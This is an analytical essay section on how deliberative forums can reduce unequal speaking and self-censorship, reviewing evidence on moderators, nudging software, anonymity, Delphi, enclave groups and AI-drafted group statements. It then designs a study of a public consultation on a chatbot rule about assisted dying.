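Even in an assembly free of company influence, some graduates would talk a lot and some dissenters would be nervous about speaking. Organisers have tried various remedies, from trained moderators to AI models that draft a group's conclusions, and researchers have tested several of them in experiments. Which remedy helps depends partly on why people are quiet. A moderator's invitation to speak may be enough for a participant who is deferring to the graduates at her table, but it puts uncomfortable pressure on one who fears their reaction.

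### Human moderators

*Technology-Supported Moderation in Online Deliberation* (Gelauff, Goel and Sakshuwong, 2026) summarises the short set of rules for moderators of deliberative polls. Moderators should draw out quiet people, avoid shows of hands and make sure the group hears both sides. They should intervene as little as possible, and they must not express opinions, add information or correct false statements. These rules make it harder for a moderator to sway the group as the discussion leaders did in São Tomé.

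According to the Friedrich Naumann Foundation, Siu has said that some moderators add their own views even after repeated training, which can deter participants from saying what they think.

Few studies have directly tested whether moderators make participation more equal. Matthias Trénel compared groups in the 2002 online discussions about rebuilding Lower Manhattan after the September 11 attacks. He found that groups with active facilitators were more inclusive than groups whose facilitators did the minimum.

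### How the Stanford platform runs a discussion

Good moderators are hard to find and expensive to train, so researchers at Stanford built software, the Online Deliberation Platform, to do much of their work. More than 30,000 people used it between 2018 and 2025, including the participants in "Shaping Our Future" and in Meta's forums on AI.

Gelauff and colleagues, who developed the platform, describe a typical session. The software randomly assigns the people who have arrived to video rooms of 8 to 15. After a recorded introduction and an ice-breaker, the screen shows a proposal with arguments for and against it. All microphones start muted. A participant who wants to talk clicks a button and either speaks at once or joins a queue that everyone can see. A turn lasts up to 45 seconds, after which the speaker can rejoin at the back of the queue. Anyone can interrupt for 15 seconds, which pauses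 the speaker's timer.

If nobody speaks for 20 seconds, the software prompts the whole room. If one person stays silent for a set time, typically three minutes, it sends them a private message such as "What are your thoughts on the proposal being discussed?" Some of these messages mention the argument the group has discussed least. A moderator at a table could hardly prompt one person without the others noticing.

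To catch abuse, the software transcribes speech as people talk and scores it for toxicity. A high score, a word on a banned list or a complaint of abuse from a participant triggers a poll of the others in the room. Human supervisors see the result and decide whether to message the speaker, mute them temporarily or remove them. This should protect people from insults, but it could also make them more cautious about voicing unpopular opinions. If someone argues that the chatbot should write the anti-immigration leaflet, the rest of the group could be asked to vote on whether that was abusive.

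The group also decides when to move on, through a private vote that any participant can start. The vote passes with a majority of the responses and at least two votes in favour. People already in the queue may finish, but anyone still working up the courage to join it misses the chance.

In the last 15 minutes, each participant can write one question for the experts, however little they have said. This makes the step more equal than the discussion. The group then ranks the questions and sends two to the panel. A question that matters to only one person will probably still rank too low to be sent.

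### Who joins the queue

A queue gives everyone the same chance to speak, but people still have to click a button to join it. In "Shaping Our Future", men took 27% more turns than women on the first day and 33% more on the second, according to Kim's data. Their turns were only about 6% and 16% longer, so most of their extra speaking time came from asking to speak more often. The average turn on the first day lasted 26 seconds, well under the limit, so a shorter limit would do little to close the gap.

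Giving priority to people who have spoken least would address unequal participation more directly. The developers considered a weighted queue, which was slightly more equitable, but early tests showed a preference for a queue whose order everyone could follow, so they chose that.

Nudges have been tested more rigorously than the queue, because the software skips some at random, which lets researchers compare silent people who received a nudge with silent people who did not. Gelauff, Goyal and colleagues (2024) found in *Estimating Contribution Quality in Online Deliberations Using a Large Language Model* that a nudge made a long-silent participant 65% more likely to ask to speak within the next 30 seconds. A language model rated what people said after a nudge as similar in quality to other contributions.

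That is a large relative increase, but its practical value depends on how many silent people would have asked to speak without a nudge. If 10 in 100 would have, a nudge would raise the number to 16 or 17, and most would still say nothing.

Nudges also go to people regardless of status. In a group of ten who took 26-second turns in strict rotation, each person would wait almost four minutes between turns, so a nudge triggered by three minutes of silence would go to everybody. This spares quiet people from feeling picked on, but it also encourages confident men to speak.

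### Software compared with human moderators

Gelauff, Nikolenko and colleagues (2023), in *Achieving Parity with Human Moderators*, compared a Japanese deliberative poll on the platform with an earlier in-person poll on a very similar topic. The platform did about as well overall, and preliminary evidence suggested that men and women took part more equally than in person. But the researchers did not assign people to the two polls at random, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. The large gaps in "Shaping Our Future" arose on the same platform, so the software alone cannot explain why the Japanese discussions were more equal.

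A Finnish experiment avoided this problem. Herne and Grönlund (*Good Deliberation Regardless of Mode?*) randomly assigned 671 people to meet face to face or on Zoom, both with human moderators, or on the Stanford platform without them. All three groups discussed drug policy and fuel taxes, learned about the issues, and shifted their opinions in the same direction by nearly the same amount. Lovio, in *671 Finns took part in the Citizens' Parliament*, reports that participants' experience of the discussions also differed little between the groups and that the automated version cost considerably less. Gelauff and colleagues report mostly the same results from a randomised trial in Nepal, where participants used the platform with sound but no video.

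These are good trials of whether software can replace moderators without changing the final opinions. They are weaker evidence about equal voice, because very different discussions can lead to similar changes of opinion. All the Finnish participants received the same briefing materials and could question experts, and this alone may have produced much of the change in opinion. All three groups also had moderation, so the experiment cannot show how much moderation achieves compared with none.

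Meeting online does not seem to do much harm in itself. *We tested deliberation's biggest assumption. It didn't hold up* reports a trial in which Nesta, a British innovation foundation, randomly assigned 280 people to 36 workshops about AI in public services, half online and half in person. Human facilitators ran all of them. Participants rated the quality of discussion, including whether everyone had the chance to contribute, at 4.76 out of 5 on average, with no significant difference between the formats. They enjoyed the in-person workshops slightly more, rating them 9.26 out of 10 compared with 8.75 for the online ones.

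Nesta argues that any difference it missed was probably smaller than the gap in enjoyment, which the experiment detected. This doesn't follow for the quality ratings, which were so close to the maximum that a real difference might not have shown up. Nesta also sells online workshops on the platform it tested.

An observer from Democracy Technologies saw some of the platform's weaknesses at Meta's 2023 forum on chatbots. Many participants did not realise they could end a turn early, so the group sat in silence until the 45 seconds ran out. A human moderator could have explained this in a sentence. Some people kept their cameras off and said nothing the whole time the observer was there, despite repeated nudges. The observer visited only a few rooms.

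### Hiding names and faces

Experiments on typed discussion go back to the 1980s. Jane Siegel and colleagues found in 1986 that groups who discussed a decision by computer participated more equally than groups who met in person. The groups using computers also took longer and insulted and swore at one another more.

In a 1991 experiment, Vitaly Dubrovsky, Sara Kiesler and Beheruz Sethna put one graduate business student in each group with three first-year undergraduates to create a difference in status. The graduate student dominated face-to-face discussions, especially on topics that seemed to call for a business student's expertise, and was more often the first to propose a decision, which mattered because early proposals had more influence. When the same groups made similar decisions by email, the undergraduates participated more equally and were as likely as the graduate student to make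 the first proposal.

Suzanne Weisband and colleagues found in 1995 that typing a discussion on computers did not remove high-status members' advantage when the others knew their status. Expectation states theory would predict this.

*Demographics and (Equal?) Voice* (Kennedy, Sokhey and colleagues, 2019), a much larger study, analysed 275 text discussions with 1,609 participants. Human moderators guided the discussions on Common Ground for Action, an American platform. Participants usually appeared under their first names, next to randomly assigned avatars, and nobody could cut off another person's comment.

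| Compared with | Group | Comments posted | Words written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | Women | 8% fewer | No significant difference |
| White participants | Non-white participants | 16% fewer | 17% fewer |
| Under-30s | Over-65s | 15% fewer | 24% fewer |

Women wrote fewer but longer comments, so they contributed about as much as men overall. The proportion of women in the group made no significant difference, unlike in the five-person groups that Karpowitz and colleagues studied. When the moderator had a recognisably female name, participation was more equal, but only because men contributed less. Men were less satisfied with the outcome in groups where women wrote a larger share of the words.

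Kennedy and colleagues also tested whether a computer program could infer participants' gender and race from their words. The program was right about gender 66.3% of the time, compared with 64.4% for always guessing the most common category. For race, the figures were 67.6% and 55.5%. The text therefore revealed almost nothing about gender but something about race. Participation also differed persistently by race but not by gender, though the match between these two patterns could be a coincidence. Kennedy and colleagues did not assign people to text or speech, three-quarters of the sample was under 30, and older participants may have typed more slowly.

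Anonymity may also encourage abuse. According to Gelauff and colleagues, a 2015 review by Dennis Friess and Christiane Eilders concluded that identifying people makes online discussion more rational and civil but may reduce participation and inclusion. A later study by Alfred Moore and colleagues suggests that organisers don't have to choose between real names and complete anonymity. It examined 45 million comments on the Huffington Post, a news website that changed its rules twice. When users had to verify their accounts but could keep a pseudonym, their comments became more complex, which the researchers took as a sign of better reasoning. Complexity fell when the site moved comments to Facebook, where most people use their real names. Other things changed on the site at the same time, so this is weaker evidence than an experiment.

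Organisers can also reduce abuse by changing how a discussion is laid out. Klein, Spada and Paulson describe a field experiment in which 640 volunteers from Italy's Democratic Party discussed electoral reform in either a normal forum or an argument map. The map arranges posts by topic, with arguments for and against each idea, which draws attention away from who wrote them. The map had about half the toxicity of the forum, and its participants made more than twice as many arguments per idea.

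But the map produced only 78 ideas, compared with 290 in the forum, and participants found it harder to use and less satisfying. Moderators spent 42 hours on it and 3 on the forum. Contributions were distributed very similarly among participants in both formats, so making discussion more polite doesn't necessarily draw in quieter people.

### Anonymous written rounds

The Delphi method takes anonymity further by replacing live discussion with rounds of questionnaires. Researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, developed it in the 1950s to collect experts' judgements on military questions. Panel members answer separately, and a coordinator sends everyone a summary, often the median answer and the reasons for unusual ones. Members then answer again, and the process repeats until the answers settle. Because members don't know who gave which answer, junior members can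 contradict senior ones, who can change their minds without embarrassment.

In 1999, Gene Rowe and George Wright reviewed experiments on Delphi, most of which tested the accuracy of estimates or forecasts. Delphi groups beat ordinary discussion groups in five studies, lost in one and tied in two. They beat the average of people's separate answers in twelve studies, lost in two and tied in two.

This is decent evidence for questions that have a correct answer, but whether a chatbot should write political leaflets is not one of them. Delphi hides individual status, but its summaries show everyone where the majority is, which can create its own pressure. Someone who learns that her answer is far from the median may move towards it because she assumes the others know better or is tired of having to explain herself.

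### Meeting separately first

Fraser argued in a 1990 essay that people with less power need places of their own to work out what they think before they face everyone else. In a 2009 article, Christopher Karpowitz, Chad Raphael and Allen Hammond proposed building such places into civic forums. They call this enclave deliberation. People who share a disadvantage first meet among themselves and may then join a mixed group.

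People without degrees could meet separately before joining the graduates, which could help with both deference and fear. In the separate meeting, nobody would seem more competent because of their education, and members could practise their arguments and find out who agrees with them. The difference in status would return when they joined the graduates, but they would arrive with prepared arguments and perhaps an ally.

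Karpowitz, Raphael and Hammond supported the idea of separate discussions for disadvantaged groups with a case study of one such forum, on municipal broadband in California. Participants gained knowledge and political confidence, and considered a range of views instead of rushing to agree. The study had no randomly assigned comparison group, so mixed groups might have done as well.

The main worry is that people who talk only with others like themselves will become more extreme, because they hear mostly arguments for one side and want the approval of people who take that side. David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and Reid Hastie tested this in Colorado by grouping about 60 people from liberal Boulder and conservative Colorado Springs with others from their own city. After discussing climate change, affirmative action and same-sex unions, the Boulder groups became more liberal and the Colorado Springs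 groups more conservative.

Clear rules and a moderator may keep like-minded groups from becoming more extreme. Kimmo Grönlund, Kaisa Herne and Maija Setälä randomly assigned 207 Finns to discuss immigration in like-minded or mixed groups, all with moderators. The like-minded groups did not become more extreme, and opponents of immigration became somewhat more tolerant even when they talked only to one another. *Beyond Polarization* (2026) reports that studies disagree, with results depending on the group's composition and the setting.

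Both experiments grouped people by opinion, whereas enclave deliberation groups them by disadvantage. People without degrees disagree about many things. In Meta's wearables forum, for example, those who had finished high school and those who had not were often furthest apart. An enclave with a range of opinions should be less likely to polarise, but it would also give its members less reassurance that others share their view.

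When disadvantaged people meet separately in an enclave, a change in their opinions is hard to interpret. If participants without degrees become more opposed to political leaflets, they may have pushed each other towards a stronger view, or they may have worked out for the first time how the leaflets would affect them. No published trial seems to have randomly assigned disadvantaged people to meet separately before joining a mixed group, which is the test organisers would most want. Some people might also resent being invited to a group for the disadvantaged.

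### Statements drafted by AI

In 2024 Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind published experiments with an AI mediator called the Habermas Machine, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Each member of a small group writes an opinion on a question in private and never has to speak in front of the others. A language model drafts possible group statements. A second model predicts how each member would rank them, and the system puts forward the statements with the best predicted support. Members rank these, criticize the winner in writing and then choose among revised versions.

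*The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) reports that 5,734 people, all from the UK, took part in a trial of AI mediation. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports that participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators about 56% of the time. That is modestly above the 50% that would mean no preference, and the human mediators were ordinary participants given the job. Groups were also less divided afterwards. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026), a follow-up paper, stresses that the AI's advantage lies more in saving time and working at scale than in superhuman skill.

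Minority views survived the drafting, at least by the researchers' measure. The first drafts gave majority and minority opinions weight in proportion to their numbers. After members wrote criticisms, the revised statements gave the minority more than its proportional share. If four people want the chatbot to write both leaflets and one wants it to write neither, the dissenter's opinion would have about a fifth of the weight in the first draft and more in the final one.

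This result has limits, since the statement might describe the dissenter's worry at length and still recommend writing both leaflets. Because the system looks for wording that most members will endorse, it may also favour vague sentences, much as the group-aware score in Anthropic's exercise favoured general rules.

Many minority views would also never reach the model. In groups of five, a view that 10% of the public holds would be missing from 59% of groups by chance. Where it did appear, it would usually have only one supporter. The model can give weight only to what people write, so if someone softens her opinion because researchers will read it, even the first draft will be based on the softened version.

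No independent team seems to have repeated the main experiments, and criticism so far has mostly been about principle. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* reviews three objections from 2025. Volpe argues that a system built to maximise agreement conflicts with Habermas's theory, which does not hold that discussion should aim at consensus. Palomo Hernández points out that the training data, the target and the method of combining rankings all involve choices about what deliberation is for. Oleart and Palomo Hernández add that technical fixes of this kind can take the politics out of political questions.

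Volpe's objection matters most here. A company can learn from a group statement that 56% of people prefer which wording is popular, but it may need to know what people disagree about. *Habermolt* (2026) describes an alternative by Fish and colleagues that produces several statements and guarantees proportional representation. Roughly, if the method produces five statements and a fifth of the participants share a view, they can expect one of the statements to represent them. A minority would then have its own statement in the record instead of a clause in somebody else's.

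AI can also supply the arguments that silent people leave out. *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions* (2025) reports two randomised experiments, with 1,786 and 2,611 participants, in which small groups talked for ten minutes. In some groups, a bot asked whether members had considered an argument that nobody had raised. This widened the range of arguments even when the group knew that the bot was an AI. Such a bot addresses Kuran's worry that when people hide their opinions, others don't hear their reasons either, though it cannot replace first-hand experience of harassment or dementia.

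*The Almost Intelligent Revolution* notes that some groups are much less willing than others to accept AI mediation. In an exercise about how AI should behave, the people who stay away because an AI is mediating may be those with the most critical opinions.

### Correcting false beliefs about others

If people keep quiet because they wrongly think they are outnumbered, an organiser can tell them how many others share their view. Leonardo Bursztyn, Alessandra González and David Yanagizawa-Drott did this in Saudi Arabia, where husbands usually had the final say on whether their wives worked. They gathered 500 young married men in Riyadh in groups of about 30, mostly from the same neighbourhoods, and asked them privately whether women should be allowed to work outside the home. About 87% said yes, but on average the men guessed that only 63% of the others in the room would.

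The researchers then told a randomly chosen half of the men the true figure for their group. All the men could choose between a gift card and signing their wives up for a job-matching service. About 32% of the informed men chose the service, compared with 23% of the others. Three to five months later, 16% of the wives of informed men had applied for a job outside the home, compared with 6% of the other wives. Telling the men the figure had no clear effect on how many wives had jobs.

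This is strong evidence that correcting a false belief can change what people do, and that the effect can last for months. But the men were making decisions about their own families, not speaking up in a meeting. A large majority also privately shared their views, which may not be true for people with unpopular views about AI. Before relying on the method, an organiser would need evidence that participants misjudge one another's views.

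Some discussion platforms show people what others think. Common Ground for Action collects participants' preferences before they talk, then shows everyone the totals at the same time. The Stanford Daily's *HAI's Digital Economy Lab launches deliberation platform in DC* describes a newer platform with a "Face of the Crowd" view, which displays the spread of other users' opinions. Washington's city government has used it to consult residents about AI in education. The same lab's working paper *Beyond Moderation* tests a related feature, in which an AI drafts consensus statements between rounds and participants vote on them. There seems to be no published experiment on either platform that switches the display on for some groups and off for others, so its effect on candour is unknown.

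Deliberative polls avoid showing participants what the majority thinks, and during discussion the Stanford platform polls them only on procedure. The organisers want to spare people pressure to agree with the majority, but this also leaves mistaken beliefs about the majority uncorrected. Whether the pressure or the mistaken beliefs do more harm probably depends on the topic.

### Ranking the evidence

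The table ranks the remedies by how directly the evidence shows that people speak more equally or act more openly on their own views.

| Remedy | Evidence | What improved | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Private nudges | Randomised, in real discussions | Silent people asked to speak more often | Many stay silent anyway |
| 2. Hiding status in typed discussion | Laboratory experiments, plus observation of real forums | Participation was more equal | More insults, slower decisions |
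| 3. Correcting beliefs about others | Randomised field experiment, outside deliberation | People acted on their private views | No help to real minorities |
| 4. AI-drafted statements | Large experiments by the system's developers | Approval and agreement | Rewards vague wording |
| 5. Delphi | Many experiments, mostly on factual questions | Accuracy | Shows everyone the majority view |
| 6. Human or automated moderation | Randomised against each other, rarely against no moderation | Similar opinion change in each format | Large gaps in speaking time can remain |
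| 7. Separate groups first | Case study, plus experiments on polarisation | Knowledge and confidence | May polarise without rules |

Nudges rank first because they were tested during real deliberation and the experiment measured whether people asked to speak, though the benefit to any one person may be small. The Saudi experiment had a more impressive effect, but nobody knows whether it would carry over to a discussion group. Moderation ranks low because the trials compared one kind with another, so they provide little evidence of how much either achieves. Separate groups may be ranked too low, since the two-stage version has hardly been tested fairly.

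## Designing a process that measures and reduces silence

An organiser has to combine several remedies, because a nudge doesn't help if the summariser later drops the opinion it drew out, and a fair summary can't include an argument that nobody made. Each step below has some support, but nobody has yet tried the whole combination.

Suppose an AI company asks members of the public what rule its chatbot should follow in this case. A user writes that her father is terminally ill and has applied for an assisted death, which is legal where he lives. She asks whether it would be wrong to support him. The chatbot could give its own opinion, set out the main arguments on each side without a verdict, or decline to discuss the morality and suggest people she could talk to. Participants have reasons to be careful about what they say, since some will have religious objections and others will have watched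 a parent die.

An independent research body runs the process online with 1,000 participants, who discuss the case in 100 groups of ten. The results are advice, and the company makes the decision.

| Step | What happens | Where it goes beyond the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Recruitment | A random sample takes part, and everyone receives the same pay | Hardly at all |
| 2. First answers | Everyone answers alone in writing, with reasons | Passing these reasons on to every group |
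| 3. Preparation | Some of the people likely to defer meet among themselves | No randomised trial has put this before a mixed discussion |
| 4. Discussion | Mixed groups talk, with managed turns | Moving people who haven't spoken to the front of the queue |
| 5. Final answers | Everyone answers alone again | Hardly at all |
| 6. Report | Every position with at least 10% support has its own section | The 10% threshold |
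| 7. Check | Participants judge whether the report states their view fairly | Whether this changes what the company does |

### Before anyone meets

The organiser posts invitations to randomly chosen addresses. Bursztyn and colleagues point out that respondents may adjust their answers to stay on good terms with researchers or to improve their chances of later benefits. The invitation should therefore say that pay and future invitations don't depend on what people say or how much they say.

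Gelauff and colleagues suggest stipends that participants can spend on fast internet, childcare, equipment or a room. A private room also helps participants speak candidly, because they may hold back if a husband can overhear the discussion.

Participants then fill in a web form alone. They rate each of the three possible replies from 0 to 10 and explain their ratings in their own words. They also say how confident they are, guess what share of the others agree with them, and say whether they expect the others to know more about the subject. The form asks direct questions because indirect methods that use lists or coin flips confuse too many people.

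The organiser chooses twelve of the written reasons, four for each reply, removes anything that identifies the writer, and gives them to every group. If a hospice nurse's argument were among them, it would reach all 100 groups even if she never spoke. The closest evidence comes from the experiments in which a bot raised arguments that a group had missed.

To choose the twelve, the organiser has to read people's reasons as well as count who feels alone. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) collected 1,000 opinions from Americans on each of two questions. It looked for the minority in two ways, by asking people whether their opinion differed from that of most Americans and by having software pick out unusual answers. The two groups overlapped by less than 10%. Many people who feel outnumbered hold fairly ordinary opinions, and someone with a rare argument may not know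 that it is rare.

The organiser withholds the totals until the end, because seeing them could discourage people who really are in the minority, even if it encouraged people who wrongly felt outnumbered.

### Meeting apart, then together

Suppose 600 participants either have no degree or expect the others to know more. These are the people most likely to defer. The organiser randomly assigns 300 of them to preparatory meetings with only each other and the other 300 to preparatory meetings that include the remaining participants. Since everyone attends a preparatory meeting, nobody has to accept an invitation to a group for the disadvantaged.

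*Deliberative democracy and inequality* (Karpowitz, Raphael and Hammond, 2009) reports that people in such separate forums could also persuade outsiders that their discussions were legitimate. *Affinity Groups, Enclave Deliberation, and Equity* (Abdullah, Karpowitz and Raphael, 2016) recommends separate stages within larger forums and illustrates them with a series of American dialogues on racism. Randomly assigning people to start in a separate stage or go straight to the mixed discussion would show whether the separate stage makes them more willing to speak later. If 10% of the comparison group never spoke in the mixed discussion, 300 people in each group would be enough to detect a fall to about 4% among those who began separately, though this calculation doesn't allow for people influencing one another.

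Everybody then joins a new group of ten for three hours. In the opening round, each person has 45 seconds to describe an experience or a worry, which takes less than eight minutes. Participants don't announce a verdict, so nobody has to defend one for the rest of the day. The round also makes room for the kind of testimony Sanders wanted.

After that, participants join a visible queue, and anyone who has not yet spoken on the topic goes to the front. This rule should be easier to follow than the weighted queue that the Stanford developers dropped, though nobody has tested it. Silent participants get one private nudge per topic, which they can ignore. The screen shows only first names, without jobs or universities.

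Participants should also know who is watching. Gelauff and colleagues report that staff on the Stanford platform can enter a room without the participants seeing them. This is useful for supervision, but participants who discover it halfway through may wonder what else the organiser hasn't told them.

When the discussion ends, everyone fills in the first questionnaire again, alone, with an added question about whether they kept anything back and why. They can answer that they feared the reaction, thought others knew better, saw no point in speaking, had no firm view or changed their mind.

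### Writing and checking the report

The report has a section for each reply that at least 10% of participants favour in the final questionnaire, including the main reasons its supporters gave. A reason given by only one person can also be included if it is new and relevant.

An AI model could quickly draft a summary of people's opinions, but someone would need to check it. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* tested 18 language models and scored how well their summaries represented each person's opinion, from 0 to 1. On a question about tariffs, the summaries scored up to 0.08 lower for people who considered themselves in the minority than for everyone else. On an open question about how AI changes life, the gap was about 0.02. When the researchers divided opinions at random, the gap was 0.001 to 0.002, so the pattern is probably real. The sizes of the gaps are rough, because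 the scores came from another model whose ratings correlated at only about 0.48 with people's.

Summaries also stopped improving once a model had processed about 100 opinions. An organiser with 1,000 opinions could therefore summarise each position separately, in batches, and have a person combine the drafts. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) recommends judging such tools by the quality of deliberation instead of user satisfaction. That makes sense here because most users belong to the majority.

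Every participant then receives the draft and says privately whether it states their view and their main reason fairly. The organiser should count these answers separately for each position. If 900 people approve and 100 do not, approval is 90%, but the 100 could be everyone who holds the minority position.

In a second check, after the company has drafted its rule, participants see the rule and several replies from a model following it. OpenAI acknowledged in 2025 that finding out whether a general change reflects people's judgements would mean asking them about the change and its effects on the model's behaviour.

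### Testing what an audience does

To measure self-censorship, the organiser adds a page after the final questionnaire with questions about three new cases, such as a user who wants an essay against assisted dying. Half of the groups read that, before they leave, members will see one another's answers next to their first names. The other half read that nobody in the group will see their answers. The organiser has to keep both promises, and should warn people at recruitment that they may have to answer a few questions in front of others.

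Since the page comes last, it can't distort the discussion or the final answers. It uses new cases because people who had just answered a question privately might repeat that answer to be consistent. Both halves should know that the company will read these answers too, or they may use the page to posture.

The closest precedent is an experiment in San Diego. In its public registration, *PC 3*, Braghieri (2023) planned for 500 students in each half and named one main outcome in advance, the average response to ten sensitive statements. All ten were oriented towards the answer that students considered more acceptable. For assisted dying, the organiser would need a pilot survey to find out which answer people think looks better, and might find that they disagree.

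The smallest gap that the test can reliably detect depends on the number of people in each half, n, and the share who give a particular answer, p:

detectable gap = (1.96 + 0.84) × √(2 × p × (1 − p) / n)

The 1.96 is the usual threshold for statistical significance, and the 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a gap of that size. Setting p at 0.5 is cautious because answers vary most when opinion is evenly split.

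| Comparison | Arithmetic | Detectable gap |
|---|---|---|
| 500 people in each half | 2.8 × √(0.5 / 500) = 2.8 × 0.0316 | 9 points |
| A minority of 50 in each half | 2.8 × √(0.5 / 50) = 2.8 × 0.1 | 28 points |
| 500 in each half, allowing for groups | 8.85 × √(1 + 9 × 0.05) = 8.85 × 1.20 | 11 points |

The last row applies to this design. People who have spent three hours together tend to give similar answers, so ten members of one group provide less information than ten strangers. The calculation assumes an intraclass correlation of 0.05, meaning 5% of the variation in answers lies between groups. Each person has nine fellow members, which gives the factor of 1 + 9 × 0.05, or 1.45.

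The organiser could avoid this loss by assigning versions to individuals within each group, but members might then compare their instructions. Testing people before they meet would also avoid the loss, but it would measure their fear of strangers rather than of the nine people they will meet. If the organiser assigns versions to whole groups, the groups for each version should be chosen at random from all the rooms. Gelauff and colleagues note that latecomers often end up in the same rooms, and giving all of those rooms one version would bias the comparison.

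An 11-point threshold is too high to reliably detect the effects that earlier studies predict. Braghieri's results imply a gap of about five points, which this test would detect only about a quarter of the time. Detecting it reliably would take around 4,500 participants. Adjusting for each person's first private answer would make up some of the shortfall. If that answer correlates at 0.7 with the answers on the test page, the detectable gap falls from about 11 points to 8. Several companies could also use the same page and pool their results.

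The organiser has to identify the minority from the first questionnaire, because using the test answers would leave out people who hid their view, whom the test was meant to study. Even with this method, 50 people in each half are enough to detect only a severe effect, such as a fall from 80% to 40% in the share who state their view. Detecting a ten-point gap among people who make up a tenth of the sample would take nearly 8,000 participants.

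A result of zero would not show that people spoke freely, because the margin of error is about seven points either way with 500 people in each half and the allowance for groups. Shifts in opposite directions could also cancel out, so the organiser should check whether people's first private answers predict their test answers less well in the half with an audience.

### Counting the views nobody voiced

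The test shows how an audience affects answers on a form, but people may behave differently in conversation. Transcripts linked to the private questionnaires measure this more directly. Two readers who don't know anyone's private answers mark which position, if any, each participant argued for.

Suppose 800 people give the same private answer before and after the discussion, and 240 of them want the chatbot to give its own opinion. If 96 of the 240 argue for this, and 336 of the other 560 argue for something else, the speaking rates are 40% and 60%. The view has 30% support in private but only 22% of the people who argue for a position argue for it (96 of 432). The calculation leaves out people whose answers changed, so that it doesn't count people who were persuaded as silent.

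The organiser still has to ask why the 144 others kept quiet. If most of them tick "others knew better", more anonymity will do little to get them to speak next time. Their answers aren't fully reliable, because someone who was afraid may say she had nothing to add.

Linking what people say to their private answers creates a record that could embarrass them, so the research body should keep the key that connects the two and never give it to the company. Removing names would not be enough. Bursztyn and colleagues cite a 2013 finding by Matthew Lease and others that supposedly anonymous worker ID numbers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for online tasks, could reveal who the workers were.

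### What to publish

Past AI exercises have published little about whose views went missing. Four tables would let outsiders judge.

| Publish | Detail that makes it useful |
|---|---|
| Speaking time and the number who never spoke | Results by gender, education and income, for everyone assigned to a group |
| Gaps between private and public answers | One figure per topic with its margin of error, including topics with no gap |
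| Statements that moderators removed | A count for each reason and for each level of education, with the wording unless it identifies or defames someone |
| What became of minority proposals | Each proposal's support, the company's decision and its explanation |

The first table can change depending on who is counted. Gelauff and colleagues list 535 participants for the 2025 forum on AI agents, but the published total was 503. They explain that the platform counts everyone assigned to a room, while reports generally count people who completed both questionnaires. Those who leave early may include the least comfortable participants. The platform also ignores a turn if the speaker leaves before it ends, so someone who left during her only turn would count as never having spoken.

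For the last table, a company could sort proposals as OpenAI did, into those adopted, deferred and set aside. OpenAI said in 2025 that it was less likely to accept changes to the higher-ranking parts of the Model Spec. A reader would need to know which part each proposal concerned, because a minority proposal might fail because it would change a higher-ranking part, not because few people supported it.

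All four tables should leave out figures based on only a few people. If only one group included a farmer without a diploma, a row for such farmers would let the rest of his group see what he had said in private.

### Reading a gap

Suppose 40% of people without an audience want the chatbot to give its own opinion, compared with 28% of those whose group will see their answers. The 40% is not necessarily the true figure, and fear may not explain the lower one. The philosopher Jeremy Bentham assumed that a secret vote would reveal an assembly's real views, and proposed holding one after a suspicious open vote, as an appeal "from the apparent to the real wish".

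Vermeule (2010), in *Open-Secret Voting*, supports the proposal to hold both an open and a secret vote, but disagrees with the reasoning that the secret vote is the real one. If it were, there would be no point in holding the open vote. Someone who believes that people judge more responsibly in public could equally call the open vote real. Vermeule recommends treating the two as a first and second opinion from the same people. The open vote shows what they will take responsibility for, and the secret vote shows what they think when nobody is pressing them.

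One of Vermeule's cases shows how much a gap can leave unresolved. In 1964, the congress of the Universal Postal Union voted on whether to exclude South Africa over apartheid.

| Vote | For exclusion | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 58 | 30 | 26 |
| Secret | 56 | 58 | 3 |

Support hardly changed between the public and private votes. Nearly all the difference could have come from delegations that abstained in public and voted against in private, so they may have hidden their view without claiming the opposite one. The totals don't show whether they feared criticism, wanted to protect trade, or were ashamed of a position they couldn't defend. An observer who thinks exclusion was right may well prefer the open vote.

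The organiser can learn a little more by asking both halves to explain their answers in writing. If people with an audience give fuller reasons that consider other users, having to answer to others may have made them think harder. Vague or shorter reasons would suggest that they were being cautious. Afterwards, the organiser could also privately ask the people with an audience which answer they want the company to use. Nobody has tried this, but it would let participants decide which of their answers was the considered one.

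Even the private figure may be inaccurate. Bursztyn and colleagues describe public answers as an upper bound on socially desirable responding, but warn that private answers can still contain some of it.

An organiser who knows the gap can partly correct for it. In the example of the 800, giving each speaker for the 30% view one and a half times the weight would return that view to its proper share. But if every disabled participant who worried about pressure to die kept quiet, no reweighting could recover their argument. Reweighting could even make the record more misleading. If the outspoken opponents gave religious reasons and the quiet ones had practical worries, extra weight would make the opposition look more religious than it was. The process therefore collects reasons in writing before participants meet.

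### Should people answer for their views?

There is a serious objection to all this privacy. Brennan and Pettit's *Unveiling the Vote* (1990) argues that people should vote openly so that they must be able to defend their choice. One vote almost never decides a large election. Suppose a voter would be $12,000 better off if one candidate won and has, on generous assumptions, a 1 in 12,000 chance of deciding the result. Voting for that candidate is then worth a dollar to him. With so little at stake, he can easily vote on a whim or out of prejudice, and if the vote is secret, nobody will ask him why. If his friends might find out how he voted, he will want a reason that they could accept too.

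The argument applies at least as strongly to a survey about chatbots. Each participant is one of 1,000 people advising a company that may ignore them all, so she loses nothing by answering carelessly.

There is some evidence that secrecy can make judgements worse. Vermeule reports that after a scandal at the 2002 Olympics, figure-skating officials made the judges' marks anonymous to reduce the advantage skaters had when a judge came from their own country. The advantage grew, probably because the public could no longer see who was responsible. Voters can also abuse a secret ballot. In the year 105, Pliny the Younger complained that Roman senators had written jokes and obscenities on theirs.

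Critics of open voting say that voters would simply please the people around them. Brennan and Pettit reply that people in a varied society move in so many circles that tailoring a vote to all of them is difficult and likely to be noticed. This is persuasive for a citizen whose colleagues, relatives and neighbours disagree, but much weaker for someone in a group of ten, who has one audience for one afternoon and can read its mood in minutes. Brennan and Pettit also accept that secrecy may be necessary where intimidation can't be removed.

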